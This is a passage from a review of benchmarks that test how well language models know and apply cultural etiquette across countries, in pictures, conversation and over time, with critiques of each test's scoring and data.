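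The correct answer is "neither" for 797 of the 2,615 stories in the corrected version. A model that never answered "neither" but judged every other story correctly would score 69.5%, close to Gemini's 65%. Progress looks very different when the country-only results are split by correct answer.

| Correct answer | Five of the best original models (average) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
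| Acceptable | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Unacceptable | 43% | 62% | 91% |
| Neither | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| First two rows combined | 60% | 80% | 94% |

On the stories where a norm applies, the knowledge gap was about 30 points for the older models (90% with the rule and 60% without it), about 17 for GPT-5.6 Luna and only 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So at least one model from 2026 can apply nearly all the etiquette in this test when given only a country's name. Stronger models have come out since, and they probably do at least as well.

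The large difference between the two newer models comes almost entirely from how they judge violations. When Singh and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no answers, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 40% of the violations and Gemini accepted 8%. This may be partly because Gemini always reasons before it answers, while the researchers ran GPT-5.6 with its hidden reasoning switched off. But asking GPT-5.6 to write a short rationale first made little difference.

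The Cultural Atlas is a public website and NormAd is a public dataset, so Gemini may have been trained on either of them. Its 94% score therefore doesn't prove that it could work out the norms of a country that its training data barely covers. A developer who only needs the model to know Egyptian table manners may not care where the knowledge came from, but the source matters a great deal for predicting how the model would do on norms that no such website describes.

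The trouble with "neither" could also affect tests built from norm-annotated dialogue, where the label "not relevant" depends on the norm in the same way. If a model were given only the conversation and the country, without the norm, it couldn't work out the correct answer for many "not relevant" turns. Explaining the label doesn't solve this. When Singh and colleagues added a definition of "neither" to the prompt, models correctly identified 33 percentage points more of the "neither" stories when given the rule, but only 12 points more when given just the country's name. The models also got more of the other stories wrong.

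### Norms carried into pictures

A model that knows a norm from text might not recognise it in a picture. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning norms from three text benchmarks into pictures for 16 countries: NormAd, CulturalBench (multiple-choice questions about cultural knowledge) and SafeWorld (a test of whether answers are safe and appropriate in different parts of the world).

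The test consists of 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one picture and three in the other. The plate with four is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the plate with three has no particular meaning. Given the country's name and a question in English, the model labels each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit only if both labels in a pair are correct, so random guessing would score about 11%.

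People from each country set the correct answers, which is an advantage over NormAd. Three annotators labelled each pair without being told the intended answer, and Yerukola and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most annotators agreed. The pictures are less natural, because image generators made or edited about 93% of them.

The researchers also gave the models a written description of the scene, either with the picture or in place of it. The table lists four of the 21 models and the share of pairs each got right.

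| Model | Picture | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 23.5% | 37.2% |

GPT-5.2 judged twice as many pairs correctly from descriptions as from pictures, so its knowledge of norms didn't fully carry over to pictures. All four models did better with the description alone than with both the description and the picture, which suggests that the picture interfered with their judgments.

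Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble reasoning about norms than seeing what is in the picture, because scores stay below 50% even with a description. This may be right, but scoring by pairs makes the models look worse than they are. A model that labelled 67% of single descriptions correctly, with independent errors, would get 45% of pairs right. That is about GPT-5.2's score, and 67% is in the same range as the newer models' country-only accuracy on NormAd. The label "neutral" could also cause some of the same confusion as "neither". No condition included the norm itself, so the results don't show whether the models didn't know a norm or failed to apply it.

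In an extra experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on about 32,000 generated pictures of norms that weren't in the test, and its score rose from 14.9% to 23.2%. Training it on pictures of the tested norms raised the score only slightly more, to 23.9%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning the tested norms. As in the experiments with Arab countries, the model may mainly have learnt how to answer this kind of question.

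Both NormAd and the picture test also show that models recognise good manners more easily than bad ones. GPT-5.2's F1 was 58.8 on culturally meaningful pictures but 17.9 on offensive ones. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller gap, 66.8 against 53.8. An assistant with this weakness would tend to tell users that rude acts are fine, which is probably worse than being too cautious.

### Whether models do worse outside the West

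Researchers often report that models know Western etiquette best. In the original NormAd tests, the stronger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones, while the weaker models did badly on all of them. Larger models and better training methods also improved results more on norms from English-speaking and European countries than on others.

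The other early evidence comes from *EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023), a collection of about 36,000 English statements about etiquette in five regions. The statements come from sources such as government-backed websites, tour guides' advice, magazines and tweets. The researchers labelled most of them by hand as acceptable or not in the region. *EtiCor++* (Dwivedi, Singh and Modi, 2025) extended the collection to about 48,000 statements and added countries such as China and Russia. The table gives results on *EtiCor* for the first three models and on *EtiCor++* for the last two.

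| Region | Delphi | Falcon-40B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 78% | 74% | 62% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| India | 71% | 71% | 52% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Middle East and Africa | 65% | 69% | 55% | 42.7% | 38.6% |
| East Asia | 63% | 67% | 55% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
| Latin America | 69% | 59% | 54% | 42.5% | 39.1% |

In the original test, all three models did best on North America and Europe. The real gap may be larger, because these scores leave out statements that a model declined to judge. Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements, declined 20% of the Latin American statements but 4% of the North American and European ones. If those count as errors, it scores 55% on Latin America and 75% on North America and Europe. Llama 3 also did best on North America and Europe before Pham and colleagues fine-tuned it.

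The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are much harder to believe. Every model in EtiCor++ scored below the chance level of 50% in every region. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 42.3% with an F1 of 0.59, which is what a model would get if it never correctly identified an unacceptable practice. That would be strange for GPT-4o, so the more likely cause is a fault in the prompt, the labels or the scoring.

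Dwivedi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the regional differences in EtiCor++ as bias against regions with less material online. GPT-4o did best on India, but its regional scores are all within 3 points of one another. It judged only 200 statements per region, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the scores don't show a gap in either direction.

Another task in EtiCor++, in which models had to identify the region a statement came from, gives better evidence of a Western default, though not in every model. Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned 48% of its statements to North America and Europe, although only a fifth came from there. But Llama 3.1 assigned too many to East Asia, and Gemma 2 assigned about three times as many to India as it should have.

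Singh and colleagues provide the most recent scores by region. They grouped NormAd's countries using a map based on the World Values Survey and averaged the country-only results of the two newer models above and five small open models.

| Group | Countries | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 5 | 58.0% | 53.3–62.5% |
| Protestant Europe | 4 | 56.0% | 51.3–59.6% |
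| English-speaking | 6 | 55.1% | 51.5–58.3% |
| Catholic Europe | 7 | 53.9% | 49.6–58.0% |
| West and South Asia | 18 | 52.6% | 49.8–55.2% |
| Orthodox Europe | 7 | 50.4% | 46.8–54.1% |
| African and Islamic | 19 | 50.4% | 47.2–53.5% |
| Latin America | 9 | 49.2% | 45.1–53.1% |

Models score highest on the Confucian countries, and no better on Orthodox Europe than on the African and Islamic group. They still score 4.7 points higher on English-speaking countries than on the African and Islamic group, but the intervals overlap. The "neither" stories shrink these differences, because each label counts for a third of the score and models almost never get "neither" right. If models did equally badly on the "neither" stories for both groups, the gap on the other stories would be about 7 points.

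The grouping creates further problems. For instance, the map puts Malta and the Philippines in Latin America. Singh and colleagues also count each "neither" story under the country it was written for, although the prompt names a different country, so a third of each group's score comes from questions about other countries.

Gemini 3.8 Flash has no separate regional scores, but its few errors limit how large the gap between regions can be. It got about 111 of the 1,818 yes-or-no stories wrong. Even if all of them were about African or Islamic countries, it would still have judged 77% of that group's 475 stories correctly, above the older models' worldwide average of 60%. So the gap on this test has almost certainly narrowed in absolute terms for the best models.

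GPT-5.6 Luna is more worrying. It accepted the behavior in 19 of 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American norm about gifts, whereas Gemini accepted it in only one. The set is small, but a regional average over many models would hide such a difference.

Western countries weren't consistently easier for models in the picture test either. Yerukola and colleagues counted how many of their 21 models scored lower on each country than they did overall. The count was 17 for Kenya and India and 16 for Indonesia, which fits the usual claim that models do worse on non-Western countries. But it was 15 for the United States, the same as for China, Peru and Vietnam, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were among the easiest countries, along with France. The American result is less certain than most because it is based on 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam.

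The evidence that models score higher on Western etiquette is fairly good for models from 2023 and 2024 and much weaker for newer ones. A developer would learn more from testing a model on the target country's etiquette than from assuming that all non-Western countries are equally risky. These scores don't measure how well a model performs as attitudes in a country change.

### Uneven questions and shared sources

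Comparing regions is only fair if the questions are equally hard, and they often aren't. One statement in EtiCor++ for North America and Europe advises visitors to read any posted guidelines before entering a European location, which is good advice anywhere. A statement for the Middle East and Africa, that men and women generally eat together, is labeled "unacceptable" for the entire region. That label is wrong for many families there, so a model that knew the region well could lose points for disagreeing with it.

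For the original EtiCor, Dwivedi and colleagues left out Israel, Congo and South Africa because their cultures differed from others in the region, and China and Russia because too few norms were available in English. The tests therefore tend to omit places that outsiders have written little about in English, where models may well do worst.

The tests are also not fully independent, because some share material. EtiCor++ includes most of EtiCor. NormAd takes all its norms from the Cultural Atlas website. Yerukola and colleagues started their picture test from 7,463 norms, of which 5,783 (77%) came from NormAd, 1,501 from SafeWorld and 179 from CulturalBench. If the Cultural Atlas is wrong or out of date about a country, the mistake could appear in both NormAd and the picture test. A model trained on the website would also have an advantage on both. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural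 Atlas records only the dominant customs of each country and leaves out variation between regions and classes.

The picture test could have checked the Cultural Atlas, because people from each country relabelled the scenes. Only 39% of the 8,456 candidate pairs passed this review. Some failed because the picture didn't match its description, and others because the annotators disagreed or gave both pictures the same label. The paper doesn't separate the failures by reason, so it's unclear how often local people rejected the norm itself.

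## Tests in conversation

Gemini 3.8 Flash could apply nearly all the etiquette in NormAd when given a country's name, but each NormAd story ends by asking whether someone's action was acceptable. In a real conversation, a model has to work out who it is talking to, notice for itself that a norm applies, choose suitable wording, and recover if the wording was wrong. It can fail at any of these steps and still state the norm correctly when asked.

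The tests below use recorded conversations, film scenes, role-play and simulated users, so they are closer to dialogue than multiple-choice questions are. Most still score one turn at a time.

### Where a known norm gets lost

Many norms depend on how well the speakers know each other and which of them has more power. From a long scene, models judge familiarity fairly well but power less well. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) compared models' answers with native speakers' annotations of 100 scenes from French and Egyptian films. On the French scenes, the agreement score for familiarity was 0.74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.70 for GPT-5.1, against 0.76 between the annotators (1 is perfect agreement). For the difference in power, the models scored 0.32 and 0.34 and the annotators 0.57. The Egyptian scenes show the same contrast, with model scores of 0.77 and 0.73 for familiarity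 but 0.23 and 0.12 for power.

For norms like NormDial's Chinese one about praise from a superior, a model that misjudges who outranks whom will apply the wrong rule. But the annotators also disagreed a good deal about power, so some of these scenes may have no clear answer.

*Dyship* (2026) describes FriendBench, which tested how well 26 models could judge two speakers' familiarity with each other from 20-second excerpts of their conversation. The models tended to answer "strangers", while people's answers were more balanced. An assistant with this bias might be too formal with friends. The models did better with audio than with transcripts, so text-only norm datasets leave out useful evidence.

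A model may correctly infer a user's culture without using it in the reply. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, put cues such as a French shop's name into conversations and then asked for a measurement. They tested units rather than norms because each country has standard units. The best models identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two, but they were much slower to switch to that country's units. Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering closed the gap. If norms work the same way, some failures that look like missing knowledge are failures to apply what the model has already learned, and a better prompt might fix them more easily than new training data.

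Other tests check whether models use the right grammar for formality and respect. Korean verb endings mark how formal a speaker is being, so an assistant can't speak Korean without choosing a level of formality. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a project by the Korean university KAIST and BMW, tested assistants for cars and found that models often failed to keep to the level they were assigned. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) found that in Persian, GPT-4 correctly used a plural pronoun for one person to show respect, but missed a further change in grammar that shows respect and intimacy together.

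Models also have trouble grading this kind of wording. Jeong and colleagues found that model judges agreed with people on Korean speech levels only 69% of the time. Adding a simple program that checks the verb endings raised agreement to 94%. Korean politeness scores that come only from a model judge may therefore be unreliable.

Repair has the least evidence. Hong and colleagues built dialogues in which someone breaks a norm and makes amends, so training material exists. *LoCar* measures whether an assistant admits a mistake when the driver points one out, but its example concerns a print shop's opening hours, and apologising for having sounded rude is a different skill.

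### Labelling violations turn by turn

Labelling each turn of a conversation is a simpler task than replying politely. When ChatGPT labelled NormDial's Chinese dialogues in 2023, it caught most violations, but nearly half of its violation labels were false alarms. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in English, where ChatGPT's recall for violations was 98.8% and its precision was 51.2%. It also recognised only 68.6% of the English turns to which the norm was irrelevant.

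These figures are out of date, and no one seems to have published a rerun with current models. The annotators who set the correct labels also started from ChatGPT's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The *MINDS* corpus, published in 2025, uses recorded speech instead of synthetic dialogue. It contains 31 conversations, 16 between a Mandarin speaker and an English speaker and 15 between a Spanish speaker and an English speaker. Each person speaks only their own language. According to the paper, the conversations are simulated or partly controlled, so they may differ from spontaneous ones.

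Five annotators labelled the Mandarin conversations and six labelled the Spanish ones, marking each turn with a norm category and whether the speaker kept or broke the norm. Several annotators often labelled the same turn, and the paper reports high agreement by Cohen's kappa in several sessions. It gives no kappa values, so readers can't tell how reliable the labels are overall or whether they are more reliable in one language.

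The paper also introduces Norm-RAG, a system that looks up written norms before it labels a turn. It works as follows.

1. The system divides a document about norms into passages, starting a new one where the meaning changes.
2. A language model describes each passage by the speaker's intent, the relationship between the speakers, the language used and the circumstances in which the norm applies.
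3. The model describes the latest part of the conversation in the same way, and the system retrieves the passages whose descriptions are most similar.
4. The model ranks these passages, labels the turn, and writes a note on the state of the conversation to help with the next turn.

In one turn in the corpus, a speaker demands that a hospital fire a junior surgeon. Both the annotators and Norm-RAG labelled the turn as following the norm for requests but breaking the norm for criticism.

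The table shows how often each model chose the right category and the right status (kept or broken).

| Model | Category, without Norm-RAG | Category, with Norm-RAG | Status, without | Status, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o family | 64.6% | 70.4% | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 67.8% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-3 (32B) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.4% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 54.4% |

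*(Without Norm-RAG, the GPT model saw only the latest turn, while the others saw the whole conversation.)*

Norm-RAG clearly helped Llama and Qwen choose the category, but it did little for Phi-4, whose status score fell slightly. Most of the gain depended on finding the right passage. When the researchers cut the norm document into fixed-length pieces, Qwen's category score was 63.2%, only about one point higher than with no document.

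The best system scored 63.6% on status, although a program that always answered "adherence" should score around 88%, because about 88% of the labels in *MINDS* are "adherence". The most likely explanation is that a status counts as correct only if the category is correct too. In that case, the best system got the status right for about 90% of the turns whose category it had found (63.6 divided by 70.4), which is hardly better than always answering "adherence". The paper gives no precision or recall for violations, so it is unclear whether Norm-RAG can find them at all.

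The paper also pools Mandarin and Spanish in these scores, which hides the comparison that matters most for transfer. Annotators labelled 24% of the Spanish norms as broken (153 of 643) but only 5% of the Mandarin ones (63 of 1,177). *MINDS* attributes differences in which norm categories are common in each language to culture. That may be partly true, but the Mandarin and Spanish data also had different speakers and annotators, and perhaps different topics.

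Separate scores would have been imprecise anyway. The 835 turns in the experiments come from only 31 conversations, and turns in the same conversation tend to resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (turns per conversation − 1) × correlation within a conversation

With 27 turns per conversation and an assumed correlation of 0.05 between turns in the same conversation, the design effect is about 2.3. The 835 turns carry as much information as roughly 360 independent ones, or about 180 per language, so a difference between the languages of less than about nine points could easily be chance. The 31 conversations are enough to show that a method helps a model on this corpus and to find interesting mistakes, but too few to estimate how well the method works for Mandarin or Spanish speakers in general.

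Other labelling results suggest that training on the annotators' own labels helps a lot. On conversations from SocialDial, ChatGPT had an F1 of only 0.41 for detecting violations, and Hua and colleagues raised the score to 0.74 by combining ChatGPT with a model fine-tuned on that dataset. For politeness in Arabic texts, *ADAB* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.56 for large language models and 0.79 for smaller models fine-tuned on the task. Some of this advantage probably comes from learning the annotators' labelling conventions, such as where they draw the line between polite and neutral, which a general model has not been trained on.

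### Taarof, a norm that runs across categories

Taarof is a Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say "Be my guest this time." A passenger who thanks the driver and leaves has misunderstood, because the offer is a courtesy and the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

This exchange is hard to label with NormDial's categories. The passenger's reply is a proper thank-you, so an annotator who applied only a norm about thanks would label it "adhered", even though the passenger wrongly treats the offer as sincere. Taarof also governs compliments, invitations, gifts and requests, so it spans several of these categories.

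*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios reviewed by native speakers. The model should use taarof in about 70% of them and be direct in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee offers a traditional tea should accept, since refusing could seem disrespectful. The model writes its reply freely, and GPT-4 judges whether it fits the expected behaviour. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

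The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models from 2024 | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians and were rarely rude in the ordinary sense. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the model's replies met expectations when the scenario called for taarof. A general politeness score would have missed most of these failures.

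Each group has only 11 people, and native speakers gave an unexpected reply nearly a fifth of the time. That may be because the expected behaviour comes from books and articles rather than a survey. One of these sources is the Cultural Atlas, the website NormAd is based on, so the two tests are not fully independent.

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Removing "in Iran" from the English version barely affected the larger models' scores. An English test can therefore badly underestimate how well a model handles taarof when someone writes to it in Persian, and Persian speakers are the people most likely to expect taarof.

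Training also helped. The researchers split the benchmark into 345 training and 105 test scenarios, keeping variants of the same scenario together. They then trained Llama 3 8B with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good replies, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer good replies to bad ones.

| Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
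|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Before training, the model thanked an opponent for praising its winning goal and said its team deserved the victory. After DPO, it called the goal a team effort and praised the opponent's side. Where taarof was expected, twelve in-context examples alone raised the model's score from 37.2% to 57.6%, nearly as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

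These gains are more convincing than the multiple-choice gains from Arab examples because the model had to produce the behaviour. Learning to refuse everything would have lowered its score in scenarios where taarof was out of place, but that score rose from 63.0% to 70.4%. The percentages imply that there were only 27 such test scenarios, however, so the rise amounts to two more correct replies. The trained model still made subtle mistakes, such as accepting strawberries from an elderly neighbour at once.

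Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't test the trained model on other cultures' norms, so their experiment doesn't show whether the training made it worse at following them. A model that has learnt to turn down a first offer could be tiresome in a country where people take a refusal at face value.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that taarof is too narrow a practice to measure how well a model knows a culture. A low score on taarof doesn't show how well a model knows Persian culture as a whole, but it can reveal a specific weakness that an average across many practices would hide.

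The models tested in TaarofBench are also old. *TARAZ* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, with short-answer questions in Persian. All still struggled with the questions about Iranian social norms, and models fine-tuned on Persian did worse than the leading commercial ones. *TARAZ* didn't test conversations, so its results don't show whether current models handle taarof better.

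### Adapting to one user

The taarof scenarios tell the model which country it is in. Real users rarely announce their culture, and not all of them follow its norms. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 simulated users from six backgrounds: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each simulated user follows some of their culture's norms and avoids others, and reveals this over 18 earlier chats without naming the culture. The user then asks a health question taken from a real forum. GPT-5.2 writes a checklist of how a reply should suit that user and scores the replies against it.

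The table shows the share of checklist items that GPT-5.2's own replies met.

| What the model received | Norms the user follows | Norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier chats | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with instructions to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The question and a list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that models default to Western norms, so they look competent mainly when a user rejects local ones. The first row supports this, because the model met nearly half of the "avoid" items when it had no information about the user. That score therefore mostly reflects its ordinary advice. The earlier chats added only three or four points in either column.

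I would treat the very low figures for norms that users follow more cautiously. The researchers picked questions relevant to over 90% of the norms, so a perfect reply might have to accommodate family decision-making, diet and several other matters at once, which a good doctor might not attempt in one answer. The judge also agreed with each of two human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. I would trust the comparison between rows more than any single percentage.

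### People using an assistant

Newer tests such as *CultureConverse* (2026), which covers multi-turn assistance in East and Southeast Asia, also rely on simulated users. Very little of the evidence comes from people who used an assistant and judged how it treated them.

The closest thing to a test of transfer in conversation is Hua and colleagues' study of SADAS, an assistant that translates between English and Mandarin and suggests more suitable wording. Participants role-played 40 conversations of about 30 turns each. The system flagged 117 serious norm violations. For each one, the English speaker chose between a plain translation and the reworded version, and picked the rewording 56 times (48%).

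Hua and colleagues count these choices as successes, since participants were supposed to pick the rewording only if it was more appropriate and kept their meaning. Participants may have rejected a rewording because it was poor, because it changed their meaning, or because there was no violation in the first place. The study recorded the English speakers' choices but not the reactions of the Mandarin speakers, who could better judge what sounded rude. It also didn't count the violations that the system missed. Even a minor correction raised the average delay from 1.5 to 6.7 seconds, a long pause in a conversation that could itself seem impolite.

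None of these studies followed people outside the source culture as they used an assistant in daily life and asked them about its directness or forms of address. Companies that run assistants have chat logs that could help, but the logs show only what users wrote, and someone who found a reply too familiar may have stopped using the assistant without saying why.

### Which human norms should an assistant follow?

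All of these tests assume that a model should behave as a person from the culture would, which users may not want. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) separate norms that apply between people from norms that apply between a person and an AI system. Tipping a waiter is a norm only between people, but a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited also applies to AI systems. The paper cites earlier research in which people expected less reciprocity from AI systems than from other people, and such expectations varied by culture.

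TaarofBench casts the model as a passenger, a guest or a student, so a high score means that it can play an Iranian convincingly. The benchmark doesn't measure whether Iranians want an assistant to practise taarof with them. If a user offers to send more details, an assistant that politely declines twice before accepting wastes the user's time. But if the user asks it to draft a reply to a dinner invitation from a colleague in Tehran, it needs to know taarof well.

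Following supposed local norms can also insult people. In one TaarofBench scenario, a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch, and GPT-4o refuses, saying that sharing food isn't appropriate "especially given our genders". The expected reply had nothing to do with gender. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting too much to a user's apparent culture can perpetuate stereotypes and ignore people who belong to two cultures.

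An assistant can't avoid local norms entirely, though. In Korean it has to choose a speech level, and a casual one may offend an older driver whatever that driver thinks about machines. A reasonable default would be for an assistant to take into account the norms that bind people when it advises them or writes for them, but to follow only a few itself, mainly those on forms of address, formality and intrusive questions. Users could then adjust this default, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend.

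Cheng and colleagues scored norms between people separately from norms between a person and an AI system. They wrote open-ended prompts based on NormAd's norms and had a model judge the replies. When the prompt didn't name a country, Gemini 2 Flash's replies broke 22% of the norms between people and 23% of the person-AI norms. The figures were 15% and 11% for GPT-4o, and 4% and 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replies from all three models broke norms less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. These models are old, human experts haven't checked the judgements, and the person-AI norms were written for people and classified by a model as relevant to AI.

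That last weakness applies to every dataset of norm-annotated dialogue. The labels describe what people expect of one another, so training an assistant on them transfers norms from people to machines, even when the user and the data come from the same culture. The most direct test would be to show people the same reply twice, attributed once to a person and once to an assistant, and compare their judgments.

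## Tests of whether models follow changes in attitudes over time

Every test described so far compares a model with a single set of correct answers, so at best it measures accuracy at one point in time. Two studies from autumn 2026 asked models about the same countries in different years. Both measure survey attitudes on subjects such as religion, democracy and abortion, and neither involves dialogue.

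### Measuring a change in opinion

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats questions on topics such as work and religion roughly every decade. It uses 408 questions that had at least 500 respondents per country in two or more years between 1985 and 2022, which gave 10,360 pairs of older and newer results from 72 countries. Six models estimated the response distribution for both years in each pair, with a separate prompt for each year.

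To measure how far opinion moved, they used the Wasserstein distance. It treats the answers as points along a scale and measures how far people would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. When the options are evenly spaced, the formula is:

distance = sum of the gaps between cumulative shares / (number of options − 1)

A cumulative share is the percentage of people who chose a given answer or any earlier one on the scale. One question, put to people in Bangladesh, was whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

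| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points. Dividing by three gives about 25 points, or 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean everyone moved from one end to the other. Saha and colleagues call a shift of 0.20 or more very strong, and only 390 pairs have one. Another 1,828 shifts are strong (0.10 to 0.20) and 5,535 are moderate. The other 2,607 pairs count as stable because their shifts are 0.03 or less, which sampling error alone could produce.

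"Very bad" was the most common answer in Bangladesh in both years, so a multiple-choice test that accepts only the most common answer would have recorded no change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs that weren't stable. Norm labels have the same weakness, because the label "violated" is the same whether 55% or 95% of people would object.

### Predictions that stay in one period

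Saha and colleagues wanted to distinguish models that miss changes over time from models that predict a country's attitudes poorly in general. For each model, they dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations that it predicted worst when the prompt named no year. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. The table shows how often a model was accurate for both years of a pair, and how often it would have been if it had given the same answer for both years as it gave when the prompt named no year.

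| Shift in opinion | Dated predictions (range of six models) | Undated answer used for both years |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong | 10–20% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is unavoidable, because no single answer can be within 0.10 of two distributions that are more than 0.20 apart. Some of the decline down the table therefore comes from the measure itself, since any model whose answers change too little between years will do worse as the real shift grows. The first two rows are more surprising, because the models would have done better on these stable and moderate pairs, which make up almost four-fifths of the benchmark, if the prompts had left out the year.

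Saha and colleagues also checked which year's data each prediction was closer to. For 80% to 87% of the pairs with a moderate or larger shift, both predictions were closer to the same year's data. Each prediction was closer to its own year's data in only 9% to 15% of pairs.

This result makes the models look worse than they are. Suppose that support for something rises from 40% to 45% and a model predicts 50% and 55%. The model gets the change exactly right, but because it is 10 points too high in both years, both predictions are closer to the newer figure. About 70% of the shifted pairs have moderate shifts, and in many of those the two survey figures differ by less than the model's typical error. But even for very strong shifts, both predictions were closer to the same year's figure in 67% to 79% of cases, and a constant error is a less likely explanation for those.

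The size of the predicted change is better evidence because a constant error doesn't affect it much. Where attitudes had shifted very strongly, the models gave identical predictions for both years in 10% to 33% of pairs. In the rest, the predicted changes were usually in the right direction, but the median was only 26% to 40% as large as the real change. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave the same answer for both years about Egyptians' confidence in environmental organisations, although the surveys show a large shift.

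The models also predicted change where there was none. In 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, their two predictions differed by more than 0.03. So the models respond to the year in the prompt, but the size of their response depends too little on how much opinion changed.

### What happens when the prompt names a year

When the prompt named no year, the models' answers were closest to the newest available survey in 46% to 48% of cases. For Llama-3.3-70B the figure was 46%, compared with about 41% if one of each country's surveys had been picked at random, so its answers lean slightly towards recent opinion.

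Naming a year in the prompt made little difference on average. Depending on the model and the year named, it improved 20% to 44% of predictions and made a similar share worse. The exception was very strong shifts in attitude, where naming the older year reduced the error of all six models by 0.03 to 0.05. For GPT-5.4, it improved 64% of these predictions and made 29% worse. Naming the newer year had no comparable benefit, even for these shifts.

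The prompts may have limited the models. Saha and colleagues told them to return only the percentages and capped the output at 120 tokens, which left little room to work out what had changed in a country. Saha and colleagues didn't try telling the models to think about the date first, but it might help, because a similar instruction about the user's background helped in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

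### Politics, family and region

Models that describe a topic well at one date don't necessarily follow changes in it. On questions about democracy and political engagement, they were accurate for both years in 71% of stable pairs but in only 17% of pairs with strong or very strong shifts. On family questions with shifts of that size, they were accurate for both years in 40% of pairs. The models got the direction of change right for 94% of the family questions but for only about half of those on democracy, inequality and work, which is roughly what guessing between two directions would achieve.

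The regions show a similar pattern. These are the results from the World Values Survey, averaged over the six models.

| Region | Accurate for both years, stable pairs | Accurate for both years, strong or very strong shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 71% | 35% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 73% | 19% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 72% | 16% |

South and Southeast Asia also scored 16% after large shifts. Opinion shifted somewhat more in the Middle East and North Africa than in Western countries (an average of 0.19 against 0.15 among these pairs), which may explain part of the gap. Regional differences were much smaller in the other survey programme, where Western countries scored 30% and the other regions scored 23% to 29%.

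Many tests of cultural knowledge wouldn't reveal this problem. A developer who tested a model on Egyptian attitudes that hadn't changed in twenty years could reasonably conclude that it handled Egypt as well as France, and later find that it was wrong about the attitudes that had changed.

### Countries on a map of values

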